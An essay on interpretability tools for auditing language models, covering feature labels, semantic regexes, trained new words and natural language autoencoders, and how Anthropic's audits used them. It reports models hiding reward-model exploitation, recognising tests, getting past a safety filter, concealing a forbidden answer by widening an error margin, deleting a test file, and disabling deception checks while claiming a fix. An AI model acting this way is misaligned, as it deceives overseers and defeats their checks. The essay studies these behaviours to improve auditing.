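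These figures are now mostly of historical interest, because Paulo and colleagues found that features from sparse autoencoders score much higher than neurons. But Huang and colleagues also doubted that natural language suits the task, since it is ambiguous, vague and dependent on context. Even "years between 2000 and 2003" does not make clear whether 2003 counts. They remark that explanations "often need their own explanations", and this also applies to features with labels such as "deception".

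Detection and fuzzing also make the task easier than it would be in practice, because about half of the test passages activate the feature. In a later, harder test, EleutherAI, the research group behind detection and fuzzing, gave Llama 3.1 8B a feature's label and a 32-token passage of ordinary web text, and asked whether the feature was active on the last token. The test used a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B.

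Llama identified 42% of the active features when given labels based on the full range of activations, compared with 34% when given labels based on top examples. A larger version of Llama reached only 44%. Telling the model each label's fuzzing score helped most, raising the figure to 58%, presumably because the model could then discount bad labels.

The false alarms were worse. Llama correctly rejected about 90% of the inactive features, but only about 50 of the 131,000 features are active at a time, so a 10% error rate would produce about 13,000 false alarms alongside 21 correct identifications. Of the features Llama marked as active based on their labels, only about one in 600 would really be active. Even if Llama rejected 99.9% of the inactive features, false alarms would still outnumber correct identifications by about six to one.

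An auditor with a few dozen features doesn't need to predict the whole dictionary, but the same arithmetic applies to one rare feature across many passages. A fitting label is, on its own, weak evidence that a rare feature fires on a passage. Labels also gave little information about how strongly an active feature fires. Llama's guesses correlated at only 0.1 to 0.2 with the true strength, so a monitor with a threshold has to use the activations themselves.

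### Patterns instead of phrases

Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, replaced free English with a small formal language. Programmers use regular expressions, or regexes, to search for patterns of characters. A semantic regex can also search for meanings. It has three basic parts:

- `[:symbol color:]` matches only the exact string "color".
- `[:lexeme color:]` matches forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring".
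- `[:field color:]` matches words for colours, such as "red" and "blue".

A writer can put these parts in sequence, separate alternatives with a vertical bar, or make a part optional with a question mark. For example, `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` means the word "a", then possibly a colour, then a flower. It matches "a red rose" and "a daisy", but not "two red roses". A writer can also restrict a pattern to a context, so that the colour field, restricted to politics, matches "Green Party" but not "green apple".

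To use the notation, the writer must decide whether a feature responds to spelling or to meaning. The feature that fires on both "coffee" and "coffin" would need `[:symbol coff:]`, but its label, "references to coffee", corresponds to `[:field coffee:]`. A reader who saw the second pattern would know to check whether the feature actually responds to spelling.

However, the parts still contain words. People who disagree about whether a polite excuse is deceptive will also disagree about whether it matches `@{:context an assistant replying to its user:}([:field deceptive statement:])`, even though this pattern looks much more precise than "the assistant deceives its user". Boggust and colleagues found that features deeper in a model needed longer patterns with more fields. The notation is therefore most exact for simple features near the start of a model, and less useful for the abstract ones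 that auditors usually look for.

The researchers compared semantic regexes with two kinds of ordinary label on features from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, both wrote and judged all the descriptions. Semantic regexes were about as accurate as labels overall, although statistical tests confirmed this only for some combinations of measure and dictionary. That is still a good result, because GPT-4o-mini had learned the regex language from a short definition and a few examples.

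The patterns were also shorter, with a median of 41 characters, compared with 139 for one kind of label and 55 for the other. To test consistency, Boggust and colleagues described the same feature several times from different random samples of its examples. The descriptions were identical 33.6% of the time for patterns, and 12.2% and 0% of the time for the two kinds of label. An auditor matching descriptions to find duplicate features would do better with patterns, but would still miss most duplicates.

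In a user study, 24 AI experts read descriptions of 12 GPT-2 features. For each feature, they wrote three phrases that should activate it and one near miss that shouldn't. Boggust and colleagues then ran the phrases through the model and measured the gap in activation between the best phrase and the near miss. The experts did as well or better with patterns on 9 of the 12 features. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because patterns would win on nine or more features about 7% of the time if the two kinds of description were equally good and each feature's result were a coin toss.

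The reasons for the differences are more useful than the count. One feature fired on times followed by "p.m.", and its pattern included "p.m." as a literal string. Everyone who saw the pattern used "p.m." in their phrases, but one person who saw the label took it to mean any time in the evening. In effect, the pattern worked because it quoted part of the examples. Labels did better when the pattern was too short. A feature for days of the week fired strongly only within full sentences, and many people who saw `[:field days of the week:]` wrote only "Monday".

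A program can combine two patterns by joining them with a vertical bar, without anyone having to interpret them. But the language has no operator for "not", so a writer can express "harmful intent outside fiction" only by putting the whole phrase, in ordinary English, inside a field or a context.

### Teaching a model a new word

A developer could also coin a new word instead of looking for an existing one. Hewitt and colleagues would rename the "sentiment neuron" something like "sentiment-M", with M for machine. They distinguish referring to a concept from understanding it, and a new name only helps people refer to it. The author of a safety case would still have to explain "deception-M", just as they would have to explain feature 4127.

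They also suggest teaching the new word to the model. A language model converts each token it reads into a list of numbers called an embedding. Researchers can add a new token, put it in ordinary prompts, and adjust only its embedding until the model responds as desired. Because nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as before unless somebody uses the word.

In one early experiment, Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained a new word for whatever distinguished the highest-scoring answers from the lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" this word, Gemma wrote an effusive one, but when they asked for one that was "extremely not" this word, it refused, saying it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. The word had never appeared with "not" in training. Refusals were often among Gemma's lowest-scoring answers,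 so the negation worked and also revealed a kind of answer that Gemma scores low. The average scores were close, though, at 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method more thoroughly on Gemma 3 4B. For each of seven concepts, such as flattery, short answers and wrong answers, they built 2,100 training examples. Each example had a question followed by "Give me a [new word] answer", an answer that showed the concept, and an ordinary answer that didn't. So the word's meaning came entirely from positive and negative examples.

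The new word closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's normal behaviour and the training examples on average, but only 36% for long answers. Putting ten examples in the prompt worked quite well for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, but for Gemma it worked far less well than a trained word. A small judge may also make poor use of a set of examples in its prompt.

The researchers then asked Gemma what the words meant. Gemma had never seen definitions of them, but for the word trained on wrong answers it described answers with "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful" content. The researchers tested such descriptions by putting them in the prompt in place of the new word. Longer descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, while the best of several one-word synonyms closed 39%. The longer description worked much less well than the word itself when the word was trained on answers that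 use "like" unusually often, closing only 32% of the gap compared with 103%.

A description can also pass this test and still mislead people. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word trained on single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, even though "lack" seems like the wrong word. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not trained on the new word, also gave much shorter answers. Hewitt and colleagues call this a machine-only synonym. A person who read in a safety case that a feature represents "lack" might expect it to concern poverty or missing information.

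These experiments help with the problem of the parrot that says "red" without knowing what follows from it. The model can combine the new word with others, as in a request for an answer that is both flattering and one sentence long, and it can apply "not" to the word. These are the beginnings of the connections that Brandom thinks a concept needs. But plugging in a description tests only whether it causes the same behaviour, not whether the model draws the right conclusions from the word, for example that a wrong answer might harm a user who relies on it. The model also can't produce the new word in these experiments, so it can't use the word to report what it is doing.

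More importantly, the model now has these connections and the auditor doesn't. The auditor gets them by asking the model for a description, which is an ordinary label written by the model. If the audit is meant to find out whether the model is deceptive, the auditor has a good reason not to trust that description. The plug-in test helps because its result depends on what a description does, not on the model's honesty.

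An auditor could try this on a feature by collecting text the model writes normally and text it writes with the feature turned up, then training a word for the difference. The word would stand for the feature's effect on the model's writing, but it wouldn't show where the feature fires.

### From an activation to a paragraph

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) criticizes older tools such as sparse autoencoders because they "don't speak for themselves". The paper's alternative, a natural language autoencoder, turns a model's activity at a single token into a short text, without using a dictionary or examples.

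Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the two parts, which start as copies of the model under study. A verbaliser reads the activation **h** and writes a text *z*. A reconstructor reads only *z* and tries to recover the activation, producing **ĥ**. They train the two together so that **ĥ** is as close to **h** as possible, and measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

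$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert \mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2}$$

Here **h̄** is the average activation. A system that always guesses the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

This formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In early trials, the verbaliser sometimes wrote gibberish that the reconstructor could still use. To address this, Anthropic first trained the verbaliser on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which read pieces of text and guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The system scored 0.3 to 0.4 after learning to write such summaries from activations, and 0.6 to 0.8 after further training. A penalty for drifting too far from the initial style helped keep the text readable.

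Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points or translating them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the texts' ordinary meaning. The texts also usually agreed with features from sparse autoencoders.

The researchers next tested whether the texts describe something that affects the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The verbaliser's text for the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the text, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activity. The model's rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

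In another test, Opus 4.6 was asked for a random odd number, with a system prompt stating that even numbers earn a reward. It usually gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the verbaliser's text so that even numbers earned a penalty, and steering with the difference made the model give odd numbers more often. This is better evidence than the rhyme test because the edit changed a reason for the answer instead of inserting the answer. They note that the experiment was sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

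### What the paragraphs get wrong

The texts contain many false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one text named a source that the passage doesn't mention. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than ones that appeared once. Deleting a true claim tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

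All of those checks concern the passage, which anyone can read. Nobody has a similar record of what the model was planning, so a false claim about a plan is much harder to catch. Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They point out that good reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to identify an activation. A number plate identifies a car but gives no information about its engine. Similarly, a text could lead the reconstructor to the right activation and still be wrong about what that activation does.

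They accept that the steering experiments show a causal connection between the model's state and its answer. But they think the state could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards certain answers, since each would respond to the edit in the same way. This seems right, though it matters more for some audits than others. A developer needs to know whether to call the state a belief in order to show that the model meant to deceive its user, but may not need to know this to stop the model from chasing rewards.

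Later results support part of the objection. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained several of these autoencoders for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Reconstruction kept improving during training, but after an early peak the texts got worse at revealing which method the model used for a maths problem and when a book was written. The verbaliser may have replaced information useful to an auditor with information that helped reconstruction more.

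They also found a partial remedy for false claims. In a short final stage of training, a judge rewarded claims it could verify against the passage and penalised those it found false. This made the texts considerably more accurate. But using the judge throughout training made them vague and full of hedges. The remedy also covers only what the judge can verify from the passage.

There is reasonable evidence that these texts can reveal things the model's own answers would leave out. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify writers' age groups and native languages, and the period of old books. It almost always did better with the verbaliser's texts than with the original writing. In another test, a broken tool made a clerical task impossible, and Qwen sometimes invented a result without disclosing it. Some of the texts from those moments mentioned "mock license records" or a fake audit,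 although the scores varied a lot between training runs.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave automated auditors a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known flaws in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. With the verbaliser, some auditors found the root cause even without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not what the habits had in common.

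The verbaliser in that exercise started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the flaws. It may have drawn on some of that knowledge instead of reading it from the activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses results in which a verbaliser's text came from its own processing rather than the monitored model's. This is a serious defect in evidence about what the model was doing at a particular moment.

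The texts are even weaker evidence that something is absent from a model. In the same exercise, the texts from a later layer's verbaliser mentioned particular habits but never reward models. An auditor who had used only that layer might have concluded that the model hadn't learned about the flaws. Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators will treat this kind of omission as clearing the model. A verbaliser may also be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a backdoor.

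Combining activations also causes problems. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders (2026)* tests activations built by adding and subtracting others, as in "king minus man plus woman". The verbaliser mostly named the result and rarely mentioned the subtracted word. So an auditor who subtracted fiction from harmful intent might get a text about harmful intent with no sign that fiction had been removed.

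The compute required limits all of this. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. An auditor therefore has to choose which tokens to examine, and that choice is much easier after something has gone wrong.

### Choosing a translation and keeping the examples

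| | Quoting | Combining | Checking | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Easy | Easy, including "not" | Predict where the feature fires | Usually found under half of the active features in ordinary text |
| Semantic regex | Short, but readers need to know the notation | Sequences and "or", but no "not" | As for a label; a program can match exact strings | About as accurate as labels |
| New term | Easy, but people need a description | "And" and "not" worked in early tests | Swap the description for the word and compare behaviour | Words closed 92% of the gap; longer descriptions closed 83% |
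| Natural language autoencoder | Easy, but long | Often loses what was subtracted | Check against the passage; edit the text and steer | Explained 60–80% of variance, with many false details |

The fidelity figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the four methods. For a claim about one feature, a label is usually the best starting point, with literal strings from the examples added where spelling matters. A new term is worth introducing if several careful labels have failed. A natural language autoencoder is better for generating hypotheses about what was happening in the model at a particular token, which an auditor can then test by other means.

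The developer should include the examples with whichever translation they choose. Suppose a safety case describes feature 4127 as "someone creates a false impression", and two auditors disagree about whether this includes honest mistakes. With only the label, they could argue at length about what "creates" means, but if the file includes the passage about the misread train timetable, they can see that the feature didn't fire on it and quickly settle that case.

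Keeping the examples also lets people replace the label later. A developer may find a better labelling method, perhaps after the original model has stopped running. An auditor may notice something the first writer missed, such as references to harm in a set of passages labelled "musicians".

People may read the examples less carefully once they have a label, much as labels made GPT-4.1-mini worse at imitating examples. An auditor could therefore read the examples and write down a guess before looking at the developer's label. If the guess and the label differ, the auditor can write a passage that fits only one of them and run it through the model.

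## How developers' audits have used examples and labels

Anthropic has published several accounts of audits in which people examined a model's features. The most detailed describes a practice audit in which the organisers already knew the right answer.

### Finding a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe a game in which a red team trained a model with a hidden flaw and four blue teams tried to find it. The red team made up 52 errors that reward models supposedly make when they score a language model's responses. One was a preference for recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate is out of place. The red team trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic documents about these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also began to exploit the other five, along with new errors it read about in a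 prompt. Marks and colleagues take this as strong evidence of a general objective of doing whatever the model believes reward models score highly. They also trained the model not to admit to this objective.

The blue teams knew none of this. To succeed, a team had to trace one of the model's odd habits to the errors in reward models and identify more than 90% of those errors.

| Team | Access | Used features? | Researcher-hours before the key discovery |
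|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model and training data | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model and training data | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | Model and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | No | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | No | No discovery after more than 70 |

Team 1's discovery took one researcher 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and went through the features that were active on the full stop. After almost 200 features, they reached one that was active on the synthetic documents about reward models.

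This feature's top examples were themselves the evidence, so the researcher could use them without knowing exactly what the feature represented or what else it fired on. Only about 450 of the 4.5 million texts in the main collection were synthetic documents, and the top examples included some of them. Top examples suit this kind of search because one incriminating document is enough, and it hardly matters which others the list leaves out. But the auditor needs the training data. Team 4, whose access resembled an outside auditor's, didn't have it and never found the objective.

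Team 2 needed more steps. They noticed a feature that fired when the model abruptly changed the subject, for instance to recommend a film, and looked at other features with similar directions. One of these fired on text in brackets, and its examples included transcripts with tags around the model's hidden reasoning. The red team had meant to remove these tags, but 44 of about 70,000 transcripts still had them. Team 2 started the model's replies with such a tag and got it to reveal more odd habits. They then listed the habits in a prompt, and the eighth most active feature was one for errors in reward models.

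Team 3 succeeded without using features. They wrote the start of the model's replies, noticed that its continuations kept mentioning reward models, and searched the training data.

### Comparing features with a text search

After the game, Marks and colleagues tried Team 1's sentence as a query in a semantic search, which ranks texts by how close their embeddings are to the query's. One of the synthetic documents ranked 20th. The search used a small separate model and had no access to the audited model, so it can't have revealed anything hidden in that model. Team 1's feature may likewise have matched one text about misbehaving AI with another.

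Features did better when the auditor started from the behaviour itself. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) gives the example of an omelette recipe with chocolate in it. A semantic search for the recipe finds other recipes. But the features active while the model writes the recipe include some for errors in reward models, as well as some for cooking. The recipe doesn't mention reward models, so similar wording can't explain this.

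Marks and colleagues also looked at the marker that opens the model's turn. Across 100 ordinary questions, 83 features fired on this marker more than 90% of the time, and two of them related to errors in reward models. An auditor could easily read 83 example sets. However, Marks and colleagues thought to look there only after seeing one of these features fire on the marker.

Anthropic's shorter account says that switching the features on and off shows that they cause the model to add chocolate to recipes. Marks and colleagues are more cautious. They report that the size of such effects usually made sense, but the direction often didn't. For some errors, turning up the relevant feature made the model much less likely to exploit them, and the researchers don't yet know why. The features clearly affect the behaviour, but an auditor who had read only their examples might well have predicted the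 wrong effect.

Marks and colleagues don't think the game clearly shows how useful interpretability is to auditors in practice. All four teams also examined a model that had something to find, so the game couldn't measure how often auditors would see a sinister pattern in the features of a harmless model. This is a real risk because people readily see patterns in top examples.

### What changed during training

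A system card is a report that a developer publishes about a model's capabilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was its first to include tests based on the model's internals. One test compared the finished model with an early snapshot, a version saved near the start of post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant). It went roughly as follows:

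1. Train a sparse autoencoder on one snapshot and check that it works about equally well on others.
2. Run the early snapshot and the final model on the same texts, and average each feature's activation over all tokens.
3. Rank the features by how much the average rose.
4. Read passages that activate the highest-ranked features, and list the output words that each feature makes more likely.
5. Label the features. A language model labelled most of them, and people labelled a few that seemed interesting.
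6. Turn some of the features down and see whether the model behaves differently.

In the notation used earlier, the ranking in step 3 uses

$$\Delta_i = \overline{f_i}^{\,\text{final}} - \overline{f_i}^{\,\text{early}}$$

where the bars are averages over the same texts. A feature can get to the top of this list whatever its label or examples. In the 2024 sketch, by contrast, developers mainly chose features by their labels, so a bad label could keep a feature out of sight.

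Several of the texts were tests that tempt a model to misbehave. The features that rose most on these tests included ones labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "Rationalism and AI safety". Anthropic concluded that the model had come to represent such tests more strongly as artificial. This would matter because a model that behaves well when it recognises a test might behave worse elsewhere.

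In the last step, the auditors tested that interpretation on 100 invented scenarios. Before any changes, Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, and in over 80% of the scenarios it remarked that it seemed to be in a test. The auditors then turned down ten features, including the four above, one at a time. They did the same with four directions calculated from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Each change made the model mention tests less often, and some made it misbehave in up to 8–9% of scenarios. Turning down ten random features had a smaller effect on its remarks about tests and never led to misbehaviour.

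This is fairly good evidence that the labels captured something about how the model treats tests. But in tests about financial crime, the model didn't misbehave no matter which feature the auditors turned down. Anthropic also chose the strength of the changes by trial and error. The ranking was most useful for raising the suspicion that the model recognises tests. An auditor who already suspects this may not need features to investigate it, because the pairs of prompts worked without any dictionary.

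Anthropic published selected passages for the four features and a table of labels for the ten features that rose most on each of six sets of texts. People wrote the labels for 13 of the table's 60 entries, and a language model wrote the other 47.

### Features as alarms

In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described features as practical tools for investigating a model's behaviour. For its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used them on a larger scale, to monitor training. This time the auditors started with a list of concepts, such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, and an automated system wrote contrasting pairs of texts to find features for each. The auditors also added features they had noticed while reading transcripts.

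The auditors regularly sampled transcripts from training and recorded each feature's highest activation in each transcript. They flagged a transcript if that value fell in the top 1% relative to a reference set. A version of Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those where the feature had fired for an ordinary reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story. People read the most worrying of the remaining groups.

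Reading the context after an alarm deals with the Voldemort problem. This step has to rule out many false alarms, because an alarm set at the top 1% flags one transcript in 100 even if nothing is wrong. If 50 features fired independently, about 39% of ordinary transcripts would set off at least one alarm. So the features select which transcripts get a closer look, and most of the evidence comes from the transcripts themselves.

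In one flagged episode, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" fired while the model searched for files that contained the grading criteria for its task. A reader can see this search in the transcript, whatever they think of the label. Another case depends much more on the label. The model had to delete some files, but a bug left it without a tool for doing so, and it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired as it considered this workaround. Anthropic was concerned that training on such an episode might teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as moral. There is less reason to worry if the feature fires on apologies and awkward workarounds in general.

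For these episodes, Anthropic published an excerpt of the transcript next to the feature's top examples, so readers can make at least a rough check. But examples don't show how a feature affects the model's behavior. In an episode where the model searched for login credentials, turning down the "unsafe and risky code" feature stopped the search because the model no longer considered that approach. Turning the feature up also stopped it, because the model called the task unsafe and refused. Anthropic thinks such features may represent both the idea of a forbidden action and a sense that it is bad.

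Short summaries can lose these complications. In one session, a safety filter stopped the model from putting a dangerous permission into a script. The model agreed with the block, then planned a way around it, while features for secrecy and policy violations fired. In its detailed analysis, Anthropic interprets these features as tracking the model getting around a check, but not as showing that the model thought this was wrong. A verbaliser's texts suggested that the model regarded its plan as legitimate. Yet the summary in the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, which seems to cover this session among others, concludes that the model was "aware" that its actions were deceptive.

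In June 2026, Anthropic drew a similar conclusion about Claude Mythos 5, writing that its interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware when its reckless or destructive actions are transgressive. "Aware" could mean that a feature for rule-breaking was active, which can be measured, or that the model understood that its user would object. The second meaning requires an argument about what the feature represents.

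### When no feature fires

So far, auditors have used examples to find a problem or illustrate one. Anthropic has also drawn conclusions from features that didn't appear.

In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic reported that it had searched for features that changed during training and found none related to deception or secrecy. It described the experiments as "far from airtight" and said they couldn't rule out strategic deception. The reported finding is much weaker than "no feature encodes deception". The search would have missed a deception feature that was just as active in the early snapshot, because its Δ would have been about zero. It would also have missed one that rose a little but ranked below the features that people looked at. The claim relied mainly on labels, since a language model had described most of the features in the published lists. Anthropic also had behavioural evidence.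 When the model misbehaved after the auditors had made it worse at recognising tests, it most often went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios rather than pursuing harmful goals of its own.

A narrower denial in the same card does rely on examples. If the features in the experiment with the tests had mixed up "this is a test" with "behave ethically", turning them down would have weakened the model's ethics directly, and the result would mean something different. Anthropic can't rule this out but considers it less likely, partly because the passages and output words for these features have no apparent connection to ethics. That seems a reasonable use of examples, because it concerns about ten features that people had examined and only makes one alternative explanation less likely.

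The clearest case of using the absence of active features as evidence comes from Mythos Preview. The model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task, but it wrote a search that was too broad and returned the answer anyway. It then submitted the answer without mentioning this, and widened its margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. Anthropic reports that "no concerning features were active" when the model wrote the search, which suggests that the overly broad search was an accident.

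Whether that follows depends on how often such features fire when a model peeks on purpose. Features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared, which is some reason to think such features would have fired here. But a model that has just seen a forbidden answer is in a different position from one planning to look. Anthropic could test this by telling the model to write a deliberately broad search and recording which features fire. If the relevant features fired in 19 out of 20 such trials, their inactivity in the real case would be strong evidence that the model did not peek on purpose.

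In another Mythos Preview episode, the model deleted a test file while trying to make other tests pass. The verbaliser's texts referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens, although the model never mentioned grading in its own writing. Anthropic found no feature for awareness of a grader, but didn't take this as evidence that the model was unaware of one. It suspects a shortcoming in the dictionary, which may have been too small to learn such a feature.

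Anthropic can consistently treat the two episodes differently, because in the second, another tool gave it evidence of what the features were missing. An auditor with only the dictionary would have seen no sign of a grader, and might have concluded that the model wasn't thinking about one.

### Arguments that a model is safe to use

A system card mostly reports results. Anthropic's risk reports are closer to safety cases, because they argue for a conclusion. The first covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 would cause a catastrophe by sabotaging its users' work. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) explains how a team at Anthropic wrote it. The team called it a risk report because "safety case" suggests more rigour than the field can offer yet.

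The team had planned to make three independent arguments: that the model couldn't commit catastrophic sabotage, that it didn't intend to, and that people would notice and stop it if it tried. Interpretability evidence would have been part of the second argument. Bowman is fairly convinced that current models have no hidden malign intentions. But the team couldn't make the second argument with high confidence, because they couldn't rule out rare cases in which something in the context makes a model act out of character.

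They instead described nine ways in which sabotage could lead to catastrophe, such as tampering with safety research or stealing the model's own weights. For each, they combined some of a few dozen smaller claims about the model and Anthropic's monitoring. Bowman mentions interpretability mostly as something to improve. Writing the report showed the team that a method they hadn't been prioritising could make part of the argument much stronger.

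The report also cites Anthropic's audits of new models as evidence that those models are unlikely to sabotage the company. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested how well such an audit works. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic and added two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit. Bowman had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly.

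He worked from transcripts, and in some of them a reader can see what is wrong with little interpretation and no theory about the model's internals. In one transcript, a user asked a model to fix a crashing program that monitored other models for deception. The model made the program stop checking for deception and reported that it had fixed the problem.

The automated auditor identified only one of the three saboteurs in its overall report. It had usually flagged the right transcripts, but averaging scores over thousands of them hid the evidence. Auditors who add up verdicts on a feature's examples could miss a rare but serious case in the same way.

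Bowman put the chance that each saboteur was trying to sabotage Anthropic above 97%, but for the harmless models he put it only below 50%. He was less sure about the harmless models partly because they behaved worse than Anthropic's released ones, and in a real audit he would have followed up the warning signs. It's also much easier to show sabotage with a few transcripts than to show that there is none.

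Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview covers evidence about the model's training and about abilities it would need to deceive its developers, such as keeping secrets. In the model's system card, Anthropic is moderately confident that Mythos Preview couldn't keep a consistent malign aim hidden throughout the audit. This judgement relies on behaviour. In one test, the auditors gave models a password, told them never to reveal it, and had another model question them. No model was especially good at keeping the password secret through a long conversation. Behaviour can also change an assessment later. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

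### What readers could check with the examples

If Anthropic published the example sets behind its tables of labels, readers could check some odd entries. In the Sonnet 4.5 table, the feature that rose most on tests about financial crime is labeled "Sexual/NSFW roleplay". People wrote this label, but Anthropic showed passages for only four features, and this isn't one of them. If the feature fires on roleplay of all kinds, its rise fits the theory that the model had become more sensitive to artificial scenarios. If it fires only on sexual content, its rise is hard to explain, and the theory loses some support.

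Readers could also test the claim that no deception or secrecy features turned up. The table has 60 entries, some for the same feature, so 50 passages per feature would come to at most 3,000. Several people could read them without seeing the labels and note any that involve deception. They might find that a feature labelled as a kind of document formatting fires mainly on forged documents. Privacy needn't be an obstacle, because the passages Anthropic showed for Sonnet 4.5 came from a public dataset.

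For Mythos Preview, readers would need the passages and also how many transcripts each feature flagged, how many the automated filter threw out, and why. Readers can't tell from the published episodes whether the "guilt and shame" feature fires in one in ten harmless transcripts or one in 10,000. Anthropic could publish these numbers without the transcripts, some of which come from its own employees' work.

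Even then, readers couldn't try near misses of their own. A developer could let them submit short texts and return the features' activations, without handing over the model. Developers could share confidential material with an outside reviewer, as Anthropic did when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read a less redacted version of the Opus 4 risk report. METR could also ask people across Anthropic for information. It disagreed with some details but accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low. A reviewer with similar access could ask for more than a feature's top examples.
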